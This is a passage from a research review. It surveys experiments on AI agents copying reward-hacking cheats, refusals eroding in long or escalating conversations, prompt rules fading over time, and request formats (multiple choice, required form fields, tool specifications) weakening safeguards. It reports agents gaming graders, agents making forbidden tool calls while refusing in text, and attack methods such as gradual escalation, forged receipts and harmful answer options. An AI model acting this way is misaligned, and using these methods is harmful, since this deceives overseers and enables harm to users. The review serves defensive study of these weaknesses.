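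The accepted label seems to work partly as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to the record showing that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Even with no cheat to copy, 44% of lone agents cheated when given a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, compared with 6% of agents with an empty record and no such sentence. The sentence about visible tests is also why 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

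Permission cannot fully explain the copying, because most agents also copied a cheat that was labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer checked the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then read the record still cheated. Even with the rejections, the record still shows a working way to pass a test that honest code cannot pass.

Vaid found that agents copied an accepted cheat less often when it was presented as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84 agents) than when the same cheat was presented as a teammate's (all 84). Who actually wrote the cheat mattered more, as agents copied 57% of cheats written by other agents but only 13% of those written by the experimenters. Histories written by hand, like those in *History Anchors*, could therefore understate how strongly a real log affects a model.

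Cheating carried over to a new problem mainly through the conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had started with an empty record. Passing on a short summary instead of the full log removed most of the effect, but the fresh agent also lost any useful information in the log.

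Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each and no labels on anyone's code. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

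Warnings from honest agents worked best before anyone accepted the cheat. After a chat message named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted. These experiments all used programming problems with a single faulty test, so they do not show whether other kinds of misconduct spread similarly.

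The ranking of models changes with the kind of cheat, so a model that resists in one experiment may copy the cheat in another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they learned to cheat the grader, then gave their passing code to other models as reference material. Claude Opus 4.7 copied a cheat that looked like ordinary test setup in 51.5% of its submissions after three examples and 84.9% after ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 15–17%. For a cruder cheat that looked out of place in the code, Opus 4.7's rate was only 15–19%.

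Hu and colleagues also examined when a cheat survives as agents pass code along a chain. Suppose that a small share *x* of the passing solutions are cheats and that each agent reads *k* of them. It meets a cheat with a probability of about *kx*, and then cheats with some probability *θ*. If honest attempts pass at a rate *u*, the share of cheats in the next round is roughly

*kθx* / *u*

Cheating therefore grows when *kθ* is larger than *u* and dies out when *kθ* is smaller. If agents read five solutions and copy a cheat 10% of the time, *kθ* is 0.5. On easy problems, where 90% of honest attempts pass (*u* = 0.9), the share of cheats nearly halves each round. On hard problems, where 30% pass (*u* = 0.3), it grows by about two-thirds each round.

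The experiments broadly followed this pattern. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally reduced the influence of the cheats, much as benign demonstrations reduced the effect of harmful ones in Llama and Gemma. On hard tasks, where honest solutions were scarce, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left. Cheating increased in one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, and their justifications for it became more frequent and more persuasive.

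## Do refusals weaken as a conversation or context grows longer?

Contexts grow long as agents work, and people can keep one chat going for weeks. In August 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI acknowledged that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade." According to the news article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, the company's example was a model that points to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later updates for risks that emerge over the course of a conversation.

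Refusals weaken in many long conversations, but length alone explains little of the decline. Neutral filler text made one model refuse more and another refuse less. Refusals declined most clearly when a user kept pursuing the same harmful goal, though much less in some models than in others. As a conversation grows, models can also become less likely to follow rules that a developer writes into the prompt, but the evidence comes mostly from one formatting rule.

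### Four causes that grow together

A long context may differ from a short one in four ways. It may contain more harmful examples, which make a harmful reply more likely, following the power law seen in many-shot jailbreaking. It contains more text overall. It may include more pressure from a user who keeps rephrasing a refused request. It also puts more distance between the next reply and the text that should guide it, such as a rule in the system prompt or the message that first revealed a harmful purpose.

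If a user asks for the same harmful thing forty times and the model sometimes gives in, all four factors increase together. Researchers can separate them by changing one at a time. They can add neutral filler to test the effect of length, repeat the original request or rule near the end to test distance, and compare a user who reacts to the model's replies with one who does not to test pressure.

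The effect of length also depends on whether the refusal comes from the model's weights or from a rule in the prompt. A trained refusal needs no reminder in the context, so distance can weaken it only by making the harmful purpose harder to recognise. A rule written in the prompt exists only in the context, and the model has to keep applying it as the conversation continues.

Studies also count failures differently. Some report the share of replies at a given point that are harmful, while others report the share of conversations that have contained a harmful reply by that point, which cannot fall as the conversations continue. Suppose each reply has a 5% chance of being harmful, however long the conversation is. About 26% of conversations will contain a harmful reply after 6 replies, and about 93% will after 51, even though the failure rate per reply has not changed.

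### Neutral text

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested how context length affects trained refusals. The researchers used AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles or descriptions of other tasks.

Padding the context with random tokens, which give a model no examples to follow, moved refusal rates in different directions across models. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks with no padding and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and fell, but Hadeliya and colleagues report the size of the drop inconsistently. Their abstract says the rate fell to about 10%, while their results section says it halved. GPT-5 refused at a high rate at every length tested, and DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal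 rate dipped slightly before rising sharply near its context limit.

Grok's lower refusal rate did not make it more dangerous, because at 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks, and its score on the harmful ones had collapsed too. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered its extra refusals. In very long contexts, a refusal rate can therefore reflect a model losing track of its task.

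In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim and colleagues found that attack success depended on the length of the context rather than the number of examples. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, using longer examples in the smaller sets so that each set could fill the same space. The topic of the examples made little difference, and a single repeated example or meaningless text could work as well as varied harmful examples.

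However, most of the prompts also told the models to drop their rules. When the instruction was harmless, the models resisted until the context approached its maximum length. The study therefore mainly shows how length changes the effect of a malicious instruction. Even with that instruction, the attacks' success rate rose, fell and rose again as the context grew.

The finding about topics also conflicts with Anil and colleagues' result that examples from a single mismatched category did not work. Kim and colleagues suggest that the conflict may be due to where the examples came from. They used examples from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones, and harmful text that a model has never seen may have more effect.

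They also compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction training. Before the training, harmful examples raised attack success more than harmless ones, as ordinary in-context learning would predict. Afterwards, the model resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. The training may have taught the model to recognise one kind of attack without making its refusals stable in long contexts generally.

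### A user who keeps asking

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested trained refusals in three open models against a user who kept pursuing the same harmful goal. They used two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user, so neither side was more capable than the other.

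They counted depth in messages, starting with the opening request at depth 0. The assistant replies at odd depths and the simulated user writes at even depths, so a conversation of depth 11 contains six assistant replies and one of depth 101 contains 51.

For the shorter conversations, the model wrote two versions of every message on both sides, which produced a tree of 2,048 possible conversations. Salmani and Lewis built ten such trees for each model and request. The number of branches doubles with every message, so for the longer conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths per model and request instead. Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply as safe or unsafe. The share of safe replies at each depth was:

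| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Salmani and Lewis also describe the share of safe replies falling from near 100% to roughly 45% by depth 11, but only in one Llama tree. The decline began around depth 3 or 4, with the assistant's second or third reply. Each share counts only the replies at that depth, so the decline does not come from counting failures cumulatively.

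GPT-OSS-20B's result contrasts with Dai and Patel's tests, where the same model hardly changed even after 128 harmful demonstrations. Resistance to a prepared list of examples therefore does not guarantee resistance to a persistent user, although the two studies used different requests and judges.

More openly harmful messages from the simulated user cannot explain the decline. Salmani and Lewis also labelled the user's messages to check whether the user got better at attacking. These messages became safer over time, with about half or more labelled safe after depths 30 to 40, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse.

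They caution that accumulated context is not necessarily the sole cause. A message that looks safe may still serve the harmful goal through indirect wording or an innocent-looking follow-up question. The number of turns, the user's messages and the assistant's earlier replies also grew together, and no condition placed a long harmless conversation before the harmful request. The classifier's labels are also somewhat uncertain, because hostile text earlier in a conversation may influence them.

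### How gradual escalation works

The results fit a general account of escalation. A model's partial answer stays in the context, so the next request has to ask for only a little more, and the context now includes examples of the assistant helping with the subject. The latest message may not mention the harmful goal at all, because earlier messages have established it.

Escalation therefore combines pressure with harmful examples the model wrote itself. It also resembles the commitment technique that Meincke and colleagues studied, which starts with a smaller request. Salmani and Lewis did not isolate any of these steps, so they present earlier concessions as a possible mechanism.

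Small tests of stronger models found less evidence of gradual weakening. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) had an attacking model press Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 for up to ten rounds. The attacker succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations, three of them in the first round. The fourth success came in the second round, after the attacker recast a request for a phishing email as security training. In the other conversations, the models settled into refusals by rounds 6 to 10.

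This pilot ran one conversation for each combination of model and goal, and the firmer refusals in later rounds may partly reflect weaker attacks. Owiredu-Ashley trained the attacker on single messages and found during development that such attackers tended to abandon their goals in long conversations. The attacker also refused to write an attack three times, always in conversations with Gemini.

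A higher average success rate in long conversations can also come from a single technique. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether payment agents would make unauthorised transfers, so it concerns rules set for the agent rather than trained refusals. At three of its difficulty levels, attackers with several turns succeeded about 14 times as often as those with one message. Nearly all of the increase came from attempts that inserted forged data, such as false receipts. These succeeded once in 2,184 single-message attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. The six other categories together succeeded 9 times in about 36,000 single-message attempts and 18 times in about 34,000 multi-turn attempts.

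### When the model has already refused

When a user keeps asking, the model's refusals also accumulate in the context. They could make later refusals more likely, since a model tends to continue patterns in its context, or they could make a milder request look reasonable next to the ones already refused.

Jordan found both effects. The experiment used the same 60 requests for negative opinions about types of institutions as the test with a harmless opening question. This time each model first received an exaggerated version of the request, which it usually refused, and then the ordinary version. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique, and in people it raises agreement slightly. These were the rates of compliance with the ordinary request:

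| Model | Asked directly | After refusing the larger request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% |

The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were within the range of chance, but the rest were not. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro started at similar rates but moved in opposite directions.

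Jordan also tried opening with an unrelated request, which the models refused as often as the larger version of the target request. This raised compliance with the target request only in Opus 5, by 16.8 percentage points, and Opus 4.5, by 10.7 points, and significantly lowered it in five models. All nine models complied more when the user retreated from a larger version of the same request than after an unrelated refusal, though in some the difference was tiny. Retreating to a smaller version of the same request therefore has some effect of its own, but the effect of having just refused depends on the model.

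The gains did not carry over to refused requests from public test sets, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant on these, and Opus 5's compliance rate fell by 13.3 points. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that following a refused request with a smaller one gets models to give dangerous help. Jordan attributes this to models staying consistent with what they earlier refused. A model that refused to rank every institution as objective fact can still offer one opinion, but a model that refused to provide harmful instructions would contradict itself by providing a shorter version.

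Jordan also cites a 2025 study by Singhania and colleagues of multilingual conversations in which testers tried to get harmful answers. Attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time, but only 6.6% of the time when the model's first response was a refusal. This does not prove that the refusal protected the model, because a model is more likely to refuse at the start when it would resist the request anyway.

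### Failures that appear late

Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, tested 13 models as agents in 35 simulated settings, such as finance and software operations. Each setting had written policies, tools and records of who had permission to do what. A simulated user adapted its requests to the agent's replies, and conversations averaged 14.7 turns. The tests mainly concerned rules and permissions in the context, so an action allowed early on could become forbidden later, for example because an approval had expired.

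Asif and colleagues ran the same situations with different limits on the number of turns. These are the shares of conversations in which five of the models did something the policies prohibited:

| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% |
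| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% |

A test that stopped after one turn would have missed most of the failures. These figures are cumulative, though, so a rising rate does not mean that the agents became less careful. GPT-4o failed in 5% of conversations on the first turn. Its cumulative rate then rose by about 2 points per turn over the next three turns, by 1.5 points per turn up to turn 8, and by less than 1 point per turn after that. New failures became rarer as the conversations continued, but this may be because the most vulnerable situations failed first, not because the agents became more careful.

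The evidence on timing is also inconsistent. In one analysis of 16 unsafe conversations, none had failed within four turns, half had failed by turn 11, and the last failed at turn 19. In the main results, however, about half of the failures across the 13 models happened within four turns, so the 16 conversations are not typical of the full set.

Adapting to the agent's replies had a clearer effect. Asif and colleagues compared their adaptive simulated user with a version that could not see the agent's previous reply. The adaptive user raised the failure rate in every model, from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 11% to 22% for GPT-4o and from 37% to 58% for Mistral Large 3. Adapting pressure to the model's replies therefore adds risk beyond that of repeated attempts.

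Some agents refused at first and broke the policy later, so a test that stops at the first refusal can overstate safety. These later violations were uncommon in the strongest models and more frequent in the weaker ones.

Problems can also appear late in real use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that, during limited use, an internal model built to work alone for very long periods had shown unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, created new tests from these observations and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access. The company attributes the gap to differences between test conditions and actual use, of which task length is only one.

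### Rules written in the prompt

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested whether models follow rules in their context less as a conversation grows, even without a hostile user. Twelve models helped debug a web application across 4,416 trials. In the second turn, each model read a policy file with eight formatting rules, of which three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. The user then asked the model to keep investigating and, somewhere between turn 5 and turn 25, requested a detailed report. Simple text matching showed which rules the report broke.

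Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. Mistral Large 3 shows the pattern most clearly. These are the shares of its reports that followed each rule when it had only the three basic tools:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
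| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with a status label | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit label | 100% | 93% | 100% |

Most of the decline comes from the rule on bullet points and, to a lesser extent, the one on code blocks, while compliance with the other prohibitions mostly stayed high. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule also fell, from 60% to 10%, but it followed its other prohibitions at least 90% of the time. It also often ignored a requirement, ending only 47% of its reports with the audit label at turn 5 and 33% at turn 25. Nemotron's results fluctuated, and Gemma-4-31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials. Gamage recorded results for each rule over time in only these four models. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that some models become less likely to follow some prohibitions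 that go against their usual style.

Gamage's main explanation is distance, meaning that the policy file competes with more text for the model's attention as the conversation grows. Gamage acknowledges another explanation, that the model follows its own earlier replies. Every reply that begins with a status label is an example of the correct format, but a reply that follows the rule against bullet points leaves nothing visible to copy, while a single reply with bullet points is an example of breaking it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the models' earlier replies stayed in the context.

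Gamage also compared conversations with and without 20 extra tool descriptions, which added about 10,000 tokens. For two models, Gamage also tested descriptions of similar length that were unrelated to cloud computing or security. These neutral descriptions had no effect on Llama 3.3 70B and accounted for 38% of the effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The content of the extra text therefore mattered more than its length, at least in these two models. Gamage did not run this control on the models whose compliance with the bullet-point rule had declined.

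Restating a rule near the end of the context would directly test the role of distance. If compliance recovered, distance would be part of the cause. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at least every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral, but does not report testing this. The figure for Qwen also comes from conversations without the extra tools, and with them Qwen followed the bullet-point rule only 10% of the time at turn 5.

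None of these rules concerned safety. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never reveal a password", but whether such security rules fade at the same rate is untested.

### Restating the original request

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested restatement using trained refusals. The study gave harmful requests, each with a related image, to models that read both images and text. One request paired a photograph of a pickpocket with a question about how to do the same. Each model answered once without tools and once with tools for zooming in, labelling the image, reading text and running code.

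All 11 models refused harmful requests less often with tools. The average share they failed to refuse rose from 32.3% to 38.0%. The increase was smallest for GPT-5.4 (14.6% to 16.8%) and largest for GLM-5V-Turbo (38.7% to 51.3%). In a separate test, Gemini 3 Flash's share rose from 33.1% to 48.2% when it used its built-in image tools.

Takehi and colleagues propose that tool results bury the harmful request, an effect they call context dilution. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, they found that failures became more common as the model made more tool calls. This is weak evidence for dilution because the model decides how many tools to call. A model that recognises a harmful request can refuse immediately, so refusals would cluster in conversations with no tool calls even without dilution.

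In their stronger test, they inserted the original request and image again just before the final answer. Every model refused more often, and the failure rate fell by 7.6% on average. Takehi and colleagues do not say whether the fall is relative or in percentage points. A relative fall would be about 3 points, or roughly half of the increase that came with the tools, which would fit their description of the remedy as partial. A fall of 7.6 points would more than cancel the increase.

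The recovery suggests that distance from the request contributes to the failures. But seeing a harmful request twice might make any model more likely to refuse. Repeating the request in the condition without tools would show how much of the recovery came from the repetition itself.

Another of their experiments suggests that the content of the tool results is not the main cause. They replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image unchanged, and the models failed to refuse at almost the same rate, 34.2% compared with 34.0%. Using tools also changed how models began their answers. Without tools, 55.6% of successful refusals opened with a direct refusal. With tools, 37.4% did, and 52.3% opened with a description of the image.

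## Does the format of a single request change whether it is refused?

The models that Takehi and colleagues tested refused about as often with a fake zoom tool as with a real one. This suggests that how a request is set up can affect whether a model refuses it, even when nothing in the prompt repeats. A possible reason is that some formats appeared in training mostly with answers and others mostly with refusals.

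The format of a single request can change whether a model refuses it. The clearest evidence concerns how developers describe tools to an agent. Most other experiments also introduced new content or a new instruction, so format may not be the only cause.

### Multiple-choice questions

A model can always refuse an open question, but if a multiple-choice question offers only harmful options, the model can refuse only by not choosing any of them.

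Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, tested 14 models on 300 harmful how-to questions, which they wrote in Chinese and translated into English. Each question had four harmful options and no option to refuse. They used seven formats. The first was the question alone, the second added the options, the third labelled it as multiple choice, and the fourth asked the model to choose. The fifth also asked for an explanation, the sixth for a procedure, and the seventh for any better method.

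GPT-4o judged the replies, and people settled the disagreements. A reply counted as harmful if it helped with the request or supported one of the options in substance, but a bare letter did not count. These are the rates of harmful replies for eight of the models in English:

| Model | Question alone (format 1) | Labelled multiple choice (3) | Choose and explain (5) | Add procedure and better method (7) |
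|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 10.0% | 34.3% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.7% | 17.0% | 34.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.7% | 18.3% | 66.0% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.3% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.3% | 37.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0% | 63.3% | 88.7% | 90.3% |

Most models gave harmful replies most often in format 5, and many of these replies included concrete harmful detail. On a stricter measure that counted only replies with such detail, the average rate in English rose from 5.0% in format 1 to 51.7% in format 5.

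Part of the jump at format 5 may come from the scoring. A single-letter answer to format 4 does not count as harmful, but the same choice does once format 5 makes the model explain it. This could be why Llama's rate rose from 9.0% to 70.0% between the two formats. The scoring matters less for GPT-4o, whose rate on the Chinese questions fell only from 31.0% to 30.0% when the researchers removed the request for an explanation from format 5.

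Safety recovered mainly at format 6. On the Chinese questions, the average rate fell by 21.4 percentage points from format 5 to format 6, and by another 2.4 at format 7. Llama's rate fell from 78.0% to 6.0%. A request for a procedure may make the harmful purpose more obvious, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. In English, DeepSeek and Mistral hardly recovered.

The recovery also weakened or disappeared on 900 further Chinese questions written by AI models. In format 5, Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful replies to 5.7% of the human-written questions but 56.3% to 99.7% of the AI-written ones, depending on which model wrote them. The AI-written questions may have been less obviously harmful, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

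Two controls suggest that the harmful options matter more than the multiple-choice layout. When the researchers removed the options but still asked GPT-4o to answer and explain, its rate fell from 31.0% to 8.7%. When they replaced the harmful options with harmless ones, the rate of seriously harmful replies in four models fell from 27–71% to at most 2%. The second control provides limited evidence, because a model explaining a harmless option has little reason to write anything harmful, even if it is willing to.

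Adding a fifth answer option that let the model refuse helped most of the models tested. The rate in format 5 fell from 96.7% to 6.7% for DeepSeek, from 66.0% to 1.0% for Qwen3-Max and from 34.3% to 1.3% for GPT-4o. Llama's rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%, and it chose the refusal option 2.0% of the time.

A small training experiment showed that a model can also learn to refuse a format. After fine-tuning only on refusals of harmful multiple-choice questions, Llama began refusing harmless ones too. When the researchers added an equal number of harmless questions in the same format to the training data, harmful replies to 60 new questions fell from 65% to zero, and the model refused none of 60 harmless ones.

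### Sentence structure and subject area

Training can also link a subject to the way people usually write about it. If nearly every geography question in the training data has the same grammatical structure, a model can learn to give a place name in response to any sentence with that structure, whatever the sentence means.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, describe structure as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. A structure *t* becomes a misleading clue to a subject *d* when

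P(*t* | *d*) ≫ P(*t*)

This means the structure is much more common in that subject than in the training data as a whole. For example, it might make up 60% of geography questions but only 2% of all questions.

To test whether models learn to link sentence structure with subject, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on about 21,600 factual statements, giving each subject its own sentence structure. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual structure, but only 40% in a structure used for another subject. It still scored 93% when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, so it was largely ignoring the meaning. Its score fell to 13% when they used random words of the right parts of speech, so structure alone was not enough.

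In one test, OLMo-2-7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests from a public collection. When a phrase from a set of reasoning exercises in its training data came before each request, the model refused 2.5%. The exercises contained no refusals, so the model may have learned to associate the phrase with answering.

The other results fit this explanation less well. A phrase from maths exercises, which presumably also contain few refusals, raised the refusal rate to 48.1% when placed before the request and 65.2% when placed after it. The model still refused 35.7% of the requests when synonyms replaced the words of the reasoning phrase but kept its structure, and 34.9% when the phrase was rewritten with a different structure. The model therefore seems to have reacted mainly to the exact wording. The phrase also set a different task, so fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more harmful help, since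 the model may have attempted the exercise instead.

Superficial cues can also make models refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that stock refusal phrases in safety training contribute significantly to this. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* that departures from the expected chat template can also weaken safety training.

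### Demands for a fixed answer

Software often needs a model's answer in a fixed form, such as a single letter, which can leave no room for "I don't know". *The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026) tested what happens when a prompt demands such an answer. The 291 tasks included questions with no possible answer, ambiguous requests that called for clarification, and draft solutions that might contain errors. In some conditions, the system prompt threatened the model, for example with shutdown. In others, it ordered the model to answer every question without declining, or gave a similar order suited to the task.

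The threat alone made almost no difference. With the order and a harmless system prompt, 8 of 11 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84.4% to 57.5% and GPT-5.4 from 78.1% to 62.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed. The drop for Gemma 3 27B, one of the eight, would not be significant under the stricter threshold that Kumar used for the conditions with a threat.

This experiment measured metacognition, the ability to recognise what one does not know, rather than refusal of harmful requests. With both the threat and the order, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered the answerable questions as well as before, but the share of unanswerable ones that it correctly declined fell from 100% to 15.7%. Much of this drop may be obedience, because the order forbade declining and the scoring counted following it as an error. The same objection applies to the *History Anchors* results.

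Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, came closer to isolating the format by keeping the question and the input the same and changing only the form of the answer. In one set of items, a social media post showed thousands of likes but none of the replies, and the question asked how people had reacted. Models answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in a form whose required fields had no such option. These are the shares of answers that invented a reaction:

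| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The required fields changed GPT-5.5's behaviour completely. Haiku invented nothing because it refused to fill in the form, which would break software that expects a completed one. Most of the other models already invented answers in prose, so the form could do little to increase this. As with the refusal option in multiple-choice questions, letting models say they lacked evidence helped GPT-5.5 but not the small open models.

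These results are about honesty. They do not show that a form makes a model more willing to help with something harmful.

### How tool descriptions weaken refusals

An agent's prompt usually includes tool specifications, which list each tool's name, purpose and inputs in a structured, code-like format. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated why models refuse less when they work as agents. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent.

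They looked for the cause in the models' internal activations. They found the refusal direction, a direction in these activations that tracks whether a model will refuse, by comparing its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then measured how well this direction separated new harmful requests from harmless ones. The score is the probability that a random harmful request lies further along the direction than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation:

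| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Longer chat without tools | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent with structured tool specifications | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same specifications as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Structured specifications with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Rewriting the specifications as plain text restored much of the separation, but replacing their content with nonsense words while keeping the structured layout did not. The layout therefore mattered more than the content. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to treat this layout as a cue to act.

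To test the cause directly, they also subtracted the average change that the structured layout produced in Llama's activations. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 5.0% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95.0% to 45.0%. Subtracting twice as much made 77.5% of the outputs unusable.

Their mitigation, SafeKeep, does not need access to a model's activations. It first asks the same model whether the request is unsafe, describing the tools in plain text. If the model judges the request safe, the agent continues as usual with the structured tool specifications. Otherwise, SafeKeep blocks the tools and starts a refusal for the model to complete. Across four models, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate on harmful agent tasks from 23.8% to 70.6%. It lowered the success rate of attacks that hide instructions in tool results from 25.6% to 2.5%.

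The same check with structured specifications raised refusals to only 45.0% on average, so the plain text increased refusals beyond the effect of the extra check. GPT-5.4 mini was an exception, refusing 66.4% of harmful tasks with the structured check and 57.4% with the plain-text one.

SafeKeep also reduced the share of harmless requests handled correctly by 4 to 13 percentage points across the four models, which the overall accuracy figures don't show. The test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so if handling a harmful request correctly means refusing it, this share is twice the accuracy minus the refusal rate on harmful requests. For Llama, this gives 2 × 52.2 − 5.0 = 99.4% without SafeKeep and 2 × 79.3 − 72.2 = 86.4% with it. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 mini handled only about 57% of harmless requests correctly with the structured check, compared with 87% with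 SafeKeep, so its higher refusal rate with the structured check came from refusing less selectively.

A weaker refusal signal only partly explains why models make unsafe tool calls for requests they refuse in chat. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched requests with and without tools. When tools were available, each model made unsafe tool calls for between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat. The refusal signal weakened in four of the models but not in Llama-3.1-70B, which still made unsafe calls for 23% of the requests it had refused.

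Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented 13–34% of the unsafe calls in four models. It prevented 90% in Gemma, which made few unsafe calls to begin with. In most of the prevented cases, the models made no tool call rather than a safer one. The signal is a doubtful measure in Qwen and Gemma, because removing it made them refuse more.

An agent's written refusal can also be misleading. In Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP* (2026), all six commercial and open models sometimes refused in text after making the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even with extra safety instructions in the system prompt. Changing the wording of the system prompt shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

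### Which results isolate the format

The experiments differ in what else changed along with the format:

| Comparison | What else changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Structured or plain-text tool specifications | Almost nothing | Refusals and the refusal signal |
| With or without the chat template | Nothing in the request | Harmful replies |
| Prose or a form with required fields | Room for an honest answer | Invented answers |
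| Open or multiple-choice question | Harmful options, then new instructions | Harmful replies |
| With or without a phrase from training | A second task | Refusals |
| With or without tools | Wording of the request | Unsafe tool calls |
| With or without an order to answer | An explicit instruction | Accuracy |

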